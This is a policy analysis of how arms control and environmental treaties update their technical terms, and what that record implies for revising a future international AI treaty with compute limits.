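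The nuclear powers can apparently accept a statement in an NPT draft that the ban treaty exists. The 2022 draft acknowledged the treaty in one factual sentence giving the dates of its adoption, entry into force and first meeting. Russia blocked that draft for other reasons, so the United States, the United Kingdom and France were evidently willing to let the sentence pass. The United Nations notes that the fourth draft of 2026, which the United States said it was ready to accept, still referred to the ban treaty. This acceptance is a small gain for the treaty's supporters, since neither draft endorsed the ban and the parties adopted neither.

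A subtler drawback may be that governments with a treaty of their own have somewhat less reason to make concessions for the sake of an NPT document. That could have contributed to the indifference that observers noticed in New York in May 2026, but the weak draft would also explain it.

### What exit can achieve without the main powers

Campaigners for the nuclear ban followed the example of the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. In 1996 a review conference on conventional weapons, working by consensus, agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to write a full ban, which they finished in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after consensus talks stalled in 2006, and governments adopted that ban in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither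 treaty.

Both bans still affected the weapons themselves. Parties to the mine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in them has almost stopped. The bans also had some effect in countries that had not joined. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, and mentioned the political climate as well as falling orders.

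The mine and cluster munition bans succeeded mainly because many of the states that joined owned the weapons and could destroy them. Most of these states had also concluded that they could defend themselves without the weapons. Every party to the nuclear ban, by contrast, had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, so joining changed little about what it may possess. The mine treaty also shows that a norm against a weapon can weaken when governments feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had all left the treaty by early 2026 because they feared Russia.

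A treaty negotiated outside the NPT without the main nuclear powers can still bind its own members more tightly and provide services such as help for victims of nuclear tests. It also offers a clear rule to governments that later decide to disarm, as South Africa once did. It cannot remove warheads from a state that refuses to join. The nuclear powers have been hostile to the ban, and in 2022 its parties complained that some of them were discouraging other states from joining. This hostility shows that these governments feared losing something, most likely the cooperation of their allies. Supporters sometimes treat it as proof that the ban is working, but allied governments would have to change their policies before the ban could be said to have succeeded in this respect.

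### Could biological weapons talks move too?

After the August 2026 session of the BWC's working group, CBW Events reported "murmurings" among individual delegates about taking work on biological weapons to a different forum if the talks fail. Richard Guthrie, who wrote the report, thinks the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be the obvious choice. Because the Protocol bans use, its parties could work on investigating alleged attacks and on the scientific advice that investigators need. The Protocol also has nothing like the BWC's Article X on peaceful cooperation, so governments would no longer have to balance a science body against a cooperation body, a task that has taken up much of the working group's time.

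For many developing countries, that second advantage is a reason to refuse. They expect cooperation in return for accepting more scrutiny, and under the Protocol they would have no treaty article to cite when asking for it. The Protocol also does not prohibit making or keeping biological weapons. Its parties could organise inspections after a suspected attack, but they would have little basis for inspecting a laboratory otherwise.

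Moving to the Geneva Protocol would not by itself remove the veto, either. Russia, Iran and the United States, which have each held up parts of the BWC text, are all parties to the Protocol. It has no regular meetings or voting rules, so governments would first have to agree on how to decide. If they chose consensus, the same delegations could block the same proposals. The ban treaty's supporters avoided this problem by going to the UN General Assembly, which already had voting rules. Governments that want better investigations of biological attacks could do the same. The Assembly has already authorized the UN Secretary-General to investigate alleged use, and it could strengthen that arrangement by majority vote, though investigators would still need the consent of the country they wanted to enter.

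## Standing technical bodies compared with five-yearly conferences

Governments can also depend less on five-yearly conferences by giving some of the work to a permanent body. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the IAEA's safeguards system all do this, and the BWC's parties have drafted a science body of their own. But keeping a treaty up to date involves four different jobs, and a body that suits one may not suit another:

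- Watching a technology, which means gathering evidence of what has become possible.
- Advising on it, which means explaining what the evidence implies for the treaty.
- Changing technical terms, such as a list of chemicals or an inspection method, which can give governments new duties.
- Judging compliance, which means deciding whether a particular government has broken the rules.

Scientists can monitor and advise without a vote, because their reports are not binding and do not count as an agreement between the parties on what the treaty means. Governments decide on technical changes, but a treaty can let them do so by majority and without ratification. Governments also retain the power to judge one another's compliance, usually after inspectors have reported the facts. An NPT or BWC review conference tries to do all of this by consensus in three or four weeks.

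### How Novichok agents reached the chemical list

Like the BWC, the CWC bans weapons by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use. The CWC also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons.

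The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board monitors scientific developments and advises the organisation on them. Governments nominate candidates, and the Director-General appoints 25 of them. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, members serve in a personal capacity on rotating terms.

The board depends on what governments are willing to reveal. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet weapons programme, had published the structures of a group of nerve agents known as Novichoks. In its report for the 2013 review conference, however, the board said it had too little information to comment on whether they existed. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), these governments kept the agents out of the treaty negotiations to protect intelligence sources and avoid publicising a new kind of weapon.

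In March 2018 someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. The United Kingdom accused Russia, which denied involvement. The Director-General then asked the board to study new nerve agents. The board recommended considering whether to add them to the schedules, writes Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*. Article XV of the CWC has a simplified procedure for such changes:

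1. A government makes a proposal. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted theirs on 16 October 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). It covered two families of Novichoks. Russia followed in November with five groups of chemicals.
2. The Director-General evaluates the proposal, and the Executive Council, a body of 41 governments, makes a recommendation within 90 days. In early 2019 the Council recommended the Western proposal by consensus but did not recommend Russia's.
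3. If no party objects within another 90 days, the recommendation becomes final. On 9 April Russia objected to the first recommendation and Burundi to the second, as CBW Events (2019) reported.
4. After an objection, the proposal goes to the yearly conference of all parties. They try for consensus but can decide by two-thirds of the votes cast.
5. An approved change binds every party 180 days after official notice, without ratification.

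Russia offered to merge the two proposals, but the Western sponsors insisted on separate decisions. Meanwhile, OPCW staff found that the fifth group in Russia's proposal did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and Russia dropped it in September. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019), issued on 27 November, notes that the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. They took effect on 7 June 2020, less than 20 months after the first proposal.

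The possibility of a vote probably helped. Western governments had won a vote at the OPCW by 82 to 24 in June 2018, so Russia had reason to expect defeat. Russia also gained something, because its revised proposal added carbamates, a class of nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War. Under a strict consensus rule, Russia's objection in April could have ended the matter. The parties changed the schedules between the CWC's five-yearly review conferences of 2018 and 2023, both of which failed to agree on a final document.

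The new list has gaps. One entry names a single Novichok rather than its whole family, and Costanzi and Koblentz point to a related family that the schedules do not cover. In August 2020, less than three months after the changes took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that was apparently not on the list. The poisoning was still illegal because the ban depends on a chemical's intended use. But a laboratory that makes an unlisted agent is not subject to the strictest declarations and inspections. Governments also did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. In April 2018, Russia had announced that it would demolish the institute where Soviet chemists are said to have developed Novichoks.

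### How the ozone treaty tightens its limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It first required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main group, the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), by the late 1990s. Under Article 6, the parties must reassess the limits at least every four years and convene expert panels at least a year beforehand. Three panels now study the atmosphere, the effects on health and the environment, and the technology and cost of substitutes.

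The parties can use these assessments to "adjust" the limits at their yearly meeting. A government has to circulate its proposal six months in advance. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. They have never used this vote because they have always reached consensus. An adjustment binds every party six months after official notice, and a party can opt out only by leaving the treaty.

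In London in June 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and two years later they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. They could tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty through the quick adjustment procedure, and the London adjustments took effect in March 1991. Adding new chemicals required an amendment, which took effect in August 1992 and only for the states that had ratified it. The parties amended the treaty again in 2016 to cover hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, and the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

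An adjustment can bind without ratification because legislatures approved the procedure when they ratified the protocol. Courts may still refuse to extend this reasoning to other decisions. In 2006 an American appeals court held that it could not enforce as law the parties' decisions on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide.

Conditions also favoured the protocol. Companies could develop substitutes at a tolerable price, and a fund paid many of the developing countries' costs. Scientists could check the results by measuring the atmosphere, where a secret weapons laboratory leaves no comparable trace. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and a year later they traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply.

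### How nuclear inspections developed

Article III of the NPT leaves the details of safeguards to agreements between each state and the IAEA, so inspection methods can develop even when review conferences fail. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the basis for these agreements in 1971. Under them, inspectors mainly checked the nuclear material that governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years.

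The agency's staff drew up stronger measures and separated those that existing agreements already allowed from those that needed new legal authority. The Board could approve the first group directly, including taking swabs for traces of nuclear material at places inspectors already visited. For the second group, the Board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. It requires governments to declare much more, from uranium mines to research, and gives inspectors access at short notice to places where a government has declared no nuclear material.

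The IAEA Board could write the Additional Protocol but could not oblige any state to accept it. More than 140 states have brought it into force, while Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have not signed it. Iran signed in 2003 and applied the protocol for two periods without ratifying it, then stopped in February 2021. The 2010 NPT action plan only encouraged the remaining states to join. The quickest improvements were therefore those inspectors could make with their existing powers.

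States can dispute even these powers. In 1992 the Board asked governments to report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it, rather than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran agreed in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it had returned to the old rule. The agency replied that one side could not change the arrangement alone. In 2009 Iran disclosed an enrichment plant it had been building inside a mountain at Fordow.

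The Board also judges compliance, by a simple majority, and reports violations to the Security Council. Its June 2025 finding against Iran passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Majority voting prevents an accused government from blocking a finding, but politics can still influence the Board's decisions. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium, and the Board expressed concern without finding a violation. The tiny quantities and South Korea's cooperation may justify that leniency, but the Board might have treated a government with fewer allies among its members less leniently.

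### The science body drafted for the BWC

The International Science Council (2025), a global federation of scientific organisations, recommended a dedicated advisory body to assess developments relevant to the BWC systematically and continuously. The BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft sets out a detailed design for a body that would only monitor and advise, with no "decision-making authority" on policy. In any case, the BWC has no list of agents to update.

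The design has three parts:

- The Review Group is open to all parties, each of which may nominate one expert. It meets for four days a year and makes a broad first review of the chosen topics.
- The Reporting Committee has up to 25 independent experts. It meets twice a year for three days and drafts findings and recommendations.
- Temporary working groups of up to 15 people, who may include outside specialists, study narrow questions. Under the October draft, one can start only if it has enough money and no party objects in writing by a deadline.

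The review conference would choose the broad themes and appoint the committee from candidates that governments nominate. Having both a large group and a small committee is a compromise. A committee of 25 can write a report but excludes most countries, while a group with an expert from every party is too large to do much drafting.

Delegates disagreed about who should receive the committee's annual reports. The UN's *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript from 18 August 2026, shows the chair, Frederico Meyer, declaring agreement on text that would have sent the reports to the five-yearly review conference. Several delegations then said they had misunderstood what they were accepting. The United Kingdom objected that saving up five reports "seriously undermines the value of that scientific advice". The United States wanted the reports to go to the yearly Meeting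 of States Parties. Russia replied that Article XII makes the review conference responsible for reviewing science, and Iran wanted the committee's work to pass through the Review Group first.

CBW Events describes the compromise that a small group led by Pakistan found the next day. The committee will report to the Review Group, which will report to the parties every year, and the review conference will receive a five-year compilation. This is a better result than Russia's reading of Article XII would have allowed, and nothing in the article prevents governments from hearing about new science sooner.

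If everything goes through the Review Group and the group must work by consensus, an expert from any one country could hold up the committee's findings. Under the October draft, each body would adopt its reports by consensus, "including different and any minority views". This could mean that every expert has to accept every finding, or only that they all agree the report describes their views accurately. Delegates discussed the question in August 2025 but reached no firm conclusion, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025).

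The second reading suits science better, since governments need to know about unresolved disagreements between experts. At a UNIDIR event in August 2026, speakers with experience of other advisory bodies said that recording dissent is legitimate and often more useful. According to the United Nations, on 21 August delegates accepted two paragraphs on the Reporting Committee only without the words "by consensus".

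They also disagreed about how to choose the experts. Niger proposed wording that would guarantee "equitable geographical representation" instead of only aiming for it. Uganda's delegate said his country has many disease outbreaks and would be shocked if others discussed them without it. Only the United States opposed any reference to geography or gender, and it did not explain why at the meeting. A strict quota could exclude a better-qualified scientist, but knowledge of outbreaks is also a form of expertise, and a committee of 25 has room for both expertise and regional balance.

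### Captured experts, ignored advice and hidden politics

People who know a technology well often earn their living from it. The ozone treaty's technology panel has included employees of companies that make or use the chemicals, because they know which substitutes work. The BWC draft also allows committee members from industry and military organisations. Excluding such people would avoid some conflicts of interest but make the advice worse, so most advisory bodies ask members to disclose their interests instead.

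In August 2026, the BWC's parties could not agree on whether experts should have to declare conflicts of interest. Russia argued that the good faith of the nominating government was enough, and that opponents could use groundless accusations to block an expert's work. Meyer asked whether anyone would punish the expert or the government if a declaration turned out to be false. Canada replied that scientists make such declarations routinely and that punishment is not the point. Panama cited the OPCW board's rules, under which a member with a conflict stands aside from the activity concerned or stops taking part. A Polish delegate who had worked with the OPCW said they had never seen a government abuse those rules.

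The OPCW's experience is a good answer to Russia's worry, especially as its member governments also accuse one another of violations. But disclosure works better against commercial interests than political pressure, because an expert can declare shares in a drug company but is unlikely to declare instructions from a ministry. Recording dissent helps, because an expert under instructions could then add an objection to a report but not remove a finding.

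Governments can also ignore good advice. In 2002 Russian forces ended a theatre siege in Moscow with an aerosol that acts on the central nervous system, and it killed more than 100 hostages. The OPCW's scientists studied such chemicals repeatedly, but the parties took until December 2021 to decide, by 85 votes to 10, that police may not use them as aerosols.

A fixed schedule makes advice harder to ignore. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, the parties have to reassess the limits after the panels report. According to UNIDIR, one lesson from the UN Secretary-General's science board is that advice has an effect only once someone translates it for diplomats, for instance in short briefs.

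A technical label can also hide a political choice. Kelle asks whether the Novichok amendment solved the CWC's compliance problems or only masked them for a time. The OPCW's lists describe the new chemicals by structure and never call them Novichoks. Russia could therefore support listing them while denying that it had made them, and the amendment did not establish who had poisoned Skripal. But if the parties had needed to agree on blame first, they would probably not have changed the list. It was reasonable to separate listing the chemicals from assigning blame, as long as nobody treats the amendment as having settled the accusation.

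The Montreal Protocol deals with this problem more openly. The date for ending production of a chemical depends partly on science, but it also determines which countries bear the cost. The double majority therefore gives developing and industrialised countries a separate say. The CWC allows any party to move a proposed change from the technical procedure to a political decision, but that party cannot veto the result.

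These bodies have worked best where the original treaty gave them a narrow subject and allowed a vote if consensus failed. They also needed reliable information and governments that could afford to comply. The proposed BWC body would have few of these advantages, but it would also need fewer because its reports would not be binding. Giving it the power to bind governments would require an amendment.

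| Body or procedure | Function | How often it acts | How it decides | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWC Scientific Advisory Board | Watching and advising | Usually twice a year | Experts seek agreement | None |
| CWC list changes | Changing technical terms | When a government makes a proposal | No objection within 90 days, or else consensus or two-thirds of votes cast | Binds all parties after 180 days |
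| CWC yearly conference | Judging compliance | Every year | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of votes cast | Can suspend a party's rights |
| Montreal Protocol panels | Watching and advising | Full assessments at least every four years | Experts seek agreement | None, but the parties must reassess the limits |
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | Changing technical terms | At any yearly meeting | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds with a double majority | Binds all parties after six months |
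| IAEA Board, on inspection methods | Changing technical terms | Several meetings a year | Simple majority | Applies where existing agreements allow it; new powers need each state's consent |
| IAEA Board, on violations | Judging compliance | Several meetings a year | Simple majority | Formal finding, which the Board reports to the Security Council |
| Proposed BWC science body | Watching and advising | Every year | Not settled by August 2026 | None |
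| NPT review conference | Reviewing the whole treaty, including compliance | Every five years | Consensus in practice | Agreed interpretations and political commitments |
| BWC review conference | Reviewing the whole treaty, including science and compliance | Every five years | Consensus in practice | Agreed interpretations and political commitments |

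## What the record implies for reviewing an AI treaty

No treaty yet limits how powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems may become, but researchers have published several drafts. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree on a global framework within a year. Whoever drafts such a treaty will have to decide how its parties revise it. The record of the NPT and the BWC supports a simple argument against copying their review conferences:

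1. AI changes much faster than a five-year review cycle.
2. Review conferences that work by consensus often end without agreement.
3. An AI treaty would rely on such conferences to stay up to date.
4. It would therefore go out of date.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. Drafters can do little about the speed of AI or the habits of diplomats, but they can choose a different way to revise the treaty.

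### How much can change between two conferences

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, gives them a large set of mostly software tasks and records how long skilled people need for each. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest figures, which show this horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

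| Time between reviews | Doublings | Growth if the pace continued |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 | About 10-fold |
| 3 years | 10 | About 1,000-fold |
| 5 years | 16.7 | About 100,000-fold |

The five-year figure is an illustration, not a forecast. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. A horizon 100,000 times longer would be about 1,350 years of full-time work, and METR could not time a person on such a task. Small changes in the doubling time also change the five-year figure greatly. METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and at that pace the horizon would grow about 33,000-fold in five years.

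The measure also favours tasks whose answers a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Epoch AI, a research group, warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is hard to verify. A model that can work ten times longer is also not necessarily ten times more dangerous.

The premise about speed holds despite these doubts. Even if the doubling time rose to a year, horizons would grow 32-fold between conferences held five years apart.

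### Which terms go out of date

Fast progress makes a treaty obsolete only where its terms depend on the state of the technology. The BWC has covered synthetic viruses without amendment because its ban depends on purpose. A rule that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons would last just as well, however capable the software became, but numerical limits become outdated much faster.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, finds that they generally set a threshold for training compute and regulate models above it. The threshold is usually lower than those in existing laws. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, and it is easier to measure than what the finished model can do.

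In 2023, the US government used a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which companies had to report on their models, although President Donald Trump revoked the rule in 2025. Suppose a treaty had made that figure a ceiling in 2023, when no known model had reached it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, discloses that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than that. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Anthropic could therefore have released most of its 2026 models without breaking the treaty, even though they can do far more than any model of 2023.

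*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because data centres too small to attract inspectors might soon be able to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models but not all, so the most capable ones may have needed more compute. Nesov is right that a compute limit could still catch the strongest models, but only if the parties kept lowering it.

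Nesov also guesses that new training methods made each operation about three times as productive in 2026. If that happened every year, then after five years a developer could do with 10^26 operations what had once taken 243 times as many. To hold capabilities where they started, the parties would have to cut the limit to about 4 × 10^23. Leaving the limit unchanged would gradually relax the rule, but each cut would bring more data centres under inspection.

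A test based on purpose or capability would go out of date more slowly but would be harder to apply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that. The institute would prefer to limit capabilities, but it concedes that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The draft therefore uses compute thresholds instead, with a ban above 10^24 operations and monitoring above 10^22. To keep these thresholds from going out of date, it would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

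### AI at consensus conferences

Governments have already raised AI in two forums that work by consensus. At the 2026 NPT review conference, the first draft called for human control over nuclear weapons. It also mentioned measures to reduce the risks from new technologies, including interference with command systems and the "entanglement" of conventional and nuclear forces. The United Nations reports that these passages were gone by the fourth draft, which referred instead to discussions of the risks and benefits of emerging technologies.

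A dispute over the principle does not easily explain the deletion, because the United States and China had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The conference president was cutting the text heavily, and the passage may have seemed dispensable. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

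The other forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose consensus rule led supporters of a landmine ban to negotiate elsewhere in the 1990s. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, since 2014. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draw up, by consensus, elements of a possible agreement and report to the review conference planned for November 2026. Guterres had wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. On 24 November he was still calling on them to start negotiating one, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Some governments have begun preparing to move the issue to the UN General Assembly, where states voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold consultations in New York.

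In October 1995, however, the same convention's first review conference adopted a binding protocol against lasers designed to blind people, before armies were using them widely. A consensus conference can therefore ban a new weapon early. But armies expected far less from blinding lasers than many governments expect from AI.

The NPT's record can be used to estimate how often an AI treaty might get an agreed update. Only five of the NPT's eleven review conferences succeeded, even if 1995 counts as a success. At that rate, a treaty with a conference every five years would get an agreed update about once every eleven years. The estimate is crude, because some disputes are specific to the NPT and BWC conferences have had better results. The real gap could also be longer, since a successful conference may not update the term that has become outdated.

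### How current instruments and drafts handle revision

GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study from a Berlin research institute, describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI as the first binding international AI treaty. The convention requires governments to make sure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no technical limits, so little in it could become outdated quickly. It does not cover national defence. The convention provides for a Conference of the Parties and for reports by each government. The conference can recommend how to interpret the convention, but an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it.

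The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer then has extra duties. The European Commission can change this threshold itself to keep up with better algorithms or hardware. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

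The superintelligence draft gives day-to-day work to a technical body and final control to an Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a compute limit immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and either government can veto it. Amendments also need consensus in the Council, and other parties may only recommend them. All parties would attend a review conference every three years. The draft models this conference on those of the NPT and the BWC but shortens the interval because AI changes quickly. It suggests that the interval may need to be shorter still.

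An earlier version of the draft, Article XIV in *If Anyone Builds It*, was less favourable to the two leading powers. Under that version, a majority of the Executive Council could change technical terms, and any party could propose an amendment, though a single party could block it.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) concentrates on when limits should end. It proposes compute limits that would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. The parties would have to agree to those conditions. If they failed to agree, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it.

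| Instrument | Who can change its terms | When |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | All parties must accept an amendment | At any time |
| EU AI Act threshold | The Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | At any time |
| Superintelligence draft | The technical body for 30 days, then the Executive Council by consensus | At any time, with a review conference every three years |
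| Earlier version of that draft | A Council majority for technical terms, all parties for amendments | At any time, with a review conference every three years |
| Finke's proposal | The parties, on conditions drawn up by a new organisation | Within five years, with a possible two-year extension |

The United Nations has begun with advice and discussion. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented a preliminary report in July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The panel can gather evidence for all countries, but it has no power to set limits for them.

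Guterres went further at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, urging governments to develop a risk framework within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). allAfrica (2026) lists the proposed elements, which include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. The list does not include a procedure for revising the framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

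### Comparing the options

Drafters have to choose who can change a limit, how often they can do so and what happens if they cannot agree.

| Option | Precedent | Failure it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly conferences that work by consensus | BWC meetings since 2003 | Governments meet regularly and decide very little |
| Experts who can adjust limits | No close precedent among the weapons treaties; the ozone panels only advise | Governments refuse to join, or developers capture the experts |
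| Majority decisions | Ozone adjustments and changes to the chemical weapons lists | An outvoted power leaves, or a majority loosens limits for profit |
| Limits stay if nobody agrees | The BWC's ban | A mistaken or outdated rule stays in place |
| Limits tighten on a schedule unless the parties stop them | The ozone treaty's phase-out dates | The schedule proves too strict, and governments demand exemptions |
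| Limits expire unless the parties renew them | New START | Limits disappear when relations are worst |

Meeting every year would shorten the gap between decisions but, as the BWC's yearly meetings show, would not remove the veto. Yearly meetings are worth having if governments can make decisions by vote; otherwise, they mostly create more occasions to disagree.

Experts could act fastest. If a new training method tripled the value of each operation, a technical body could propose a lower limit within weeks. But experts can be wrong, and the people who understand the question best may work for a company with a large stake in the answer. The superintelligence draft's 30-day rule is a sensible compromise for emergencies because it limits the damage from a mistake, but it also lets a single government restore the old limit by doing nothing.

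Majority voting would prevent a single state from vetoing a change. Governments accepted it for ozone and chemical weapons because the original treaties confined it to technical terms. But lowering a compute limit could shut down an industry's most valuable projects, even though the limit looks technical. If smaller states could impose a lower limit on the United States or China, neither would be likely to join. An AI treaty could adapt the ozone treaty's double majority by requiring approval from two-thirds of all parties and from most of the states that train the largest models. With only two such states, however, "most" means both, so each would have a veto again.

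The rule for deadlock therefore matters most. Suppose that the technical body reports in the treaty's third year that models below the limit can now help design a pathogen, and one leading government blocks any change:

- If limits stay, companies may lawfully go on training such models.
- If limits expire, the blocking government gets even more than it asked for at the end of the term.
- If limits fall on a schedule, that government has to win others over to stop the next cut.

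If the treaty lowers its compute limit on a schedule, whoever wants a looser rule has to persuade the other parties. To match Nesov's guess about efficiency, the treaty would cut the limit each year to a third of the previous year's level. The parties could pause the cuts by a large majority, and exempt uses that the technical body considers safe, such as medical systems.

This arrangement can go wrong if the drafters misjudged the technology or limited the wrong thing. If efficiency stopped improving, a limit that fell by two-thirds a year would soon block harmless work. The choice of measure also matters. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the initial stage of its training. Kaplan points out that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models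 learn to solve science problems and write code. A treaty that limited only pretraining loss could therefore miss much of what makes a model dangerous. If changing the measure required consensus, a state that benefited from the gap could block the change.

The other danger is pressure to loosen the treaty's limits. The ozone treaty required industrialised countries to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical" uses. The parties then allowed the United States to use more than a third of its 1991 level that year. The pressure to loosen an AI treaty would be much greater. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, while executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown. Exemptions should therefore be public, temporary and open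 to challenge by any party.

The one advantage of expiry is that governments seeking concessions can withhold their agreement to a new term. The NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states gave up this leverage in 1995. But Finke notes that AI developers who expect a treaty to lapse could use its last years to prepare for rapid growth, and that companies would know exactly when to lobby. As New START showed, limits can also lapse when only one side wants to keep them. A five-year term with no automatic extension would be dangerous for a limit on AI. Drafters could keep some of the leverage by making benefits, such as access to shared computing power, depend on renewal while the limits continue.

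An AI treaty should probably make technical limits easier to tighten than to relax. If a limit is too strict, it delays useful products until governments correct it. But a limit that is too loose may allow someone to build and copy a dangerous model, and no conference could recall the copies. It is reasonable to let a technical body or a majority tighten limits for a short time, and to require broader agreement to relax them. The case for this is weaker if the limits also hold back medicine or poorer countries' access to AI, because delay then causes deaths too.

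### Objections to the comparison

Governments built the nuclear arsenals, whereas private companies build the leading AI models. The ozone and chemical weapons treaties also regulate private industry, so this difference is less of a problem for revision than secrecy is. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. An expert body for a treaty could face the same restriction, and governments would then have to vote on limits without seeing the evidence for them.

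Companies have offered to disclose more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This would tie revision to evidence about safety instead of a fixed schedule. But a company that can change its own promise has more freedom than a party to a treaty, which could make such access and conditions compulsory.

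Another objection is that a treaty among 190 states is the wrong model because so few of them lead in AI. Guterres said in Barbados that two countries and a limited number of companies hold the capacity to turn AI into weapons. Arms control between the United States and Russia may be a better guide. Under New START, a commission of the two governments met regularly and could adjust technical procedures without amending the treaty. A similar commission could update a compute limit quickly if the United States and China both wanted to. But either country could end the whole arrangement, as the United States did with the ABM Treaty.

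An agreement between two governments would also leave out most of the people it affected. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the summit that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them, and that they should be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency. According to allAfrica, 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in a discussion on AI. The leading powers may not need these countries' consent to limit their own companies, but they will need their help if developers move abroad.

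Software is also hard to inspect. IAEA inspectors can weigh plutonium, but someone can copy a trained model in minutes and hide it on a few disks. The nuclear comparison works better for the chips and data centres that training requires, which the superintelligence draft would put under inspection. In other respects AI resembles biology, where the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. A better revision procedure cannot solve these inspection problems. If the parties lower a limit but cannot tell who obeys it, the limit will hold back honest governments and may give others an advantage.

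Some drafters hope to build the limits into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that states would still have to renegotiate thresholds continuously, tightening or relaxing them as evidence changed. No mechanism would stop a country with its own chip factories from leaving out the protections.

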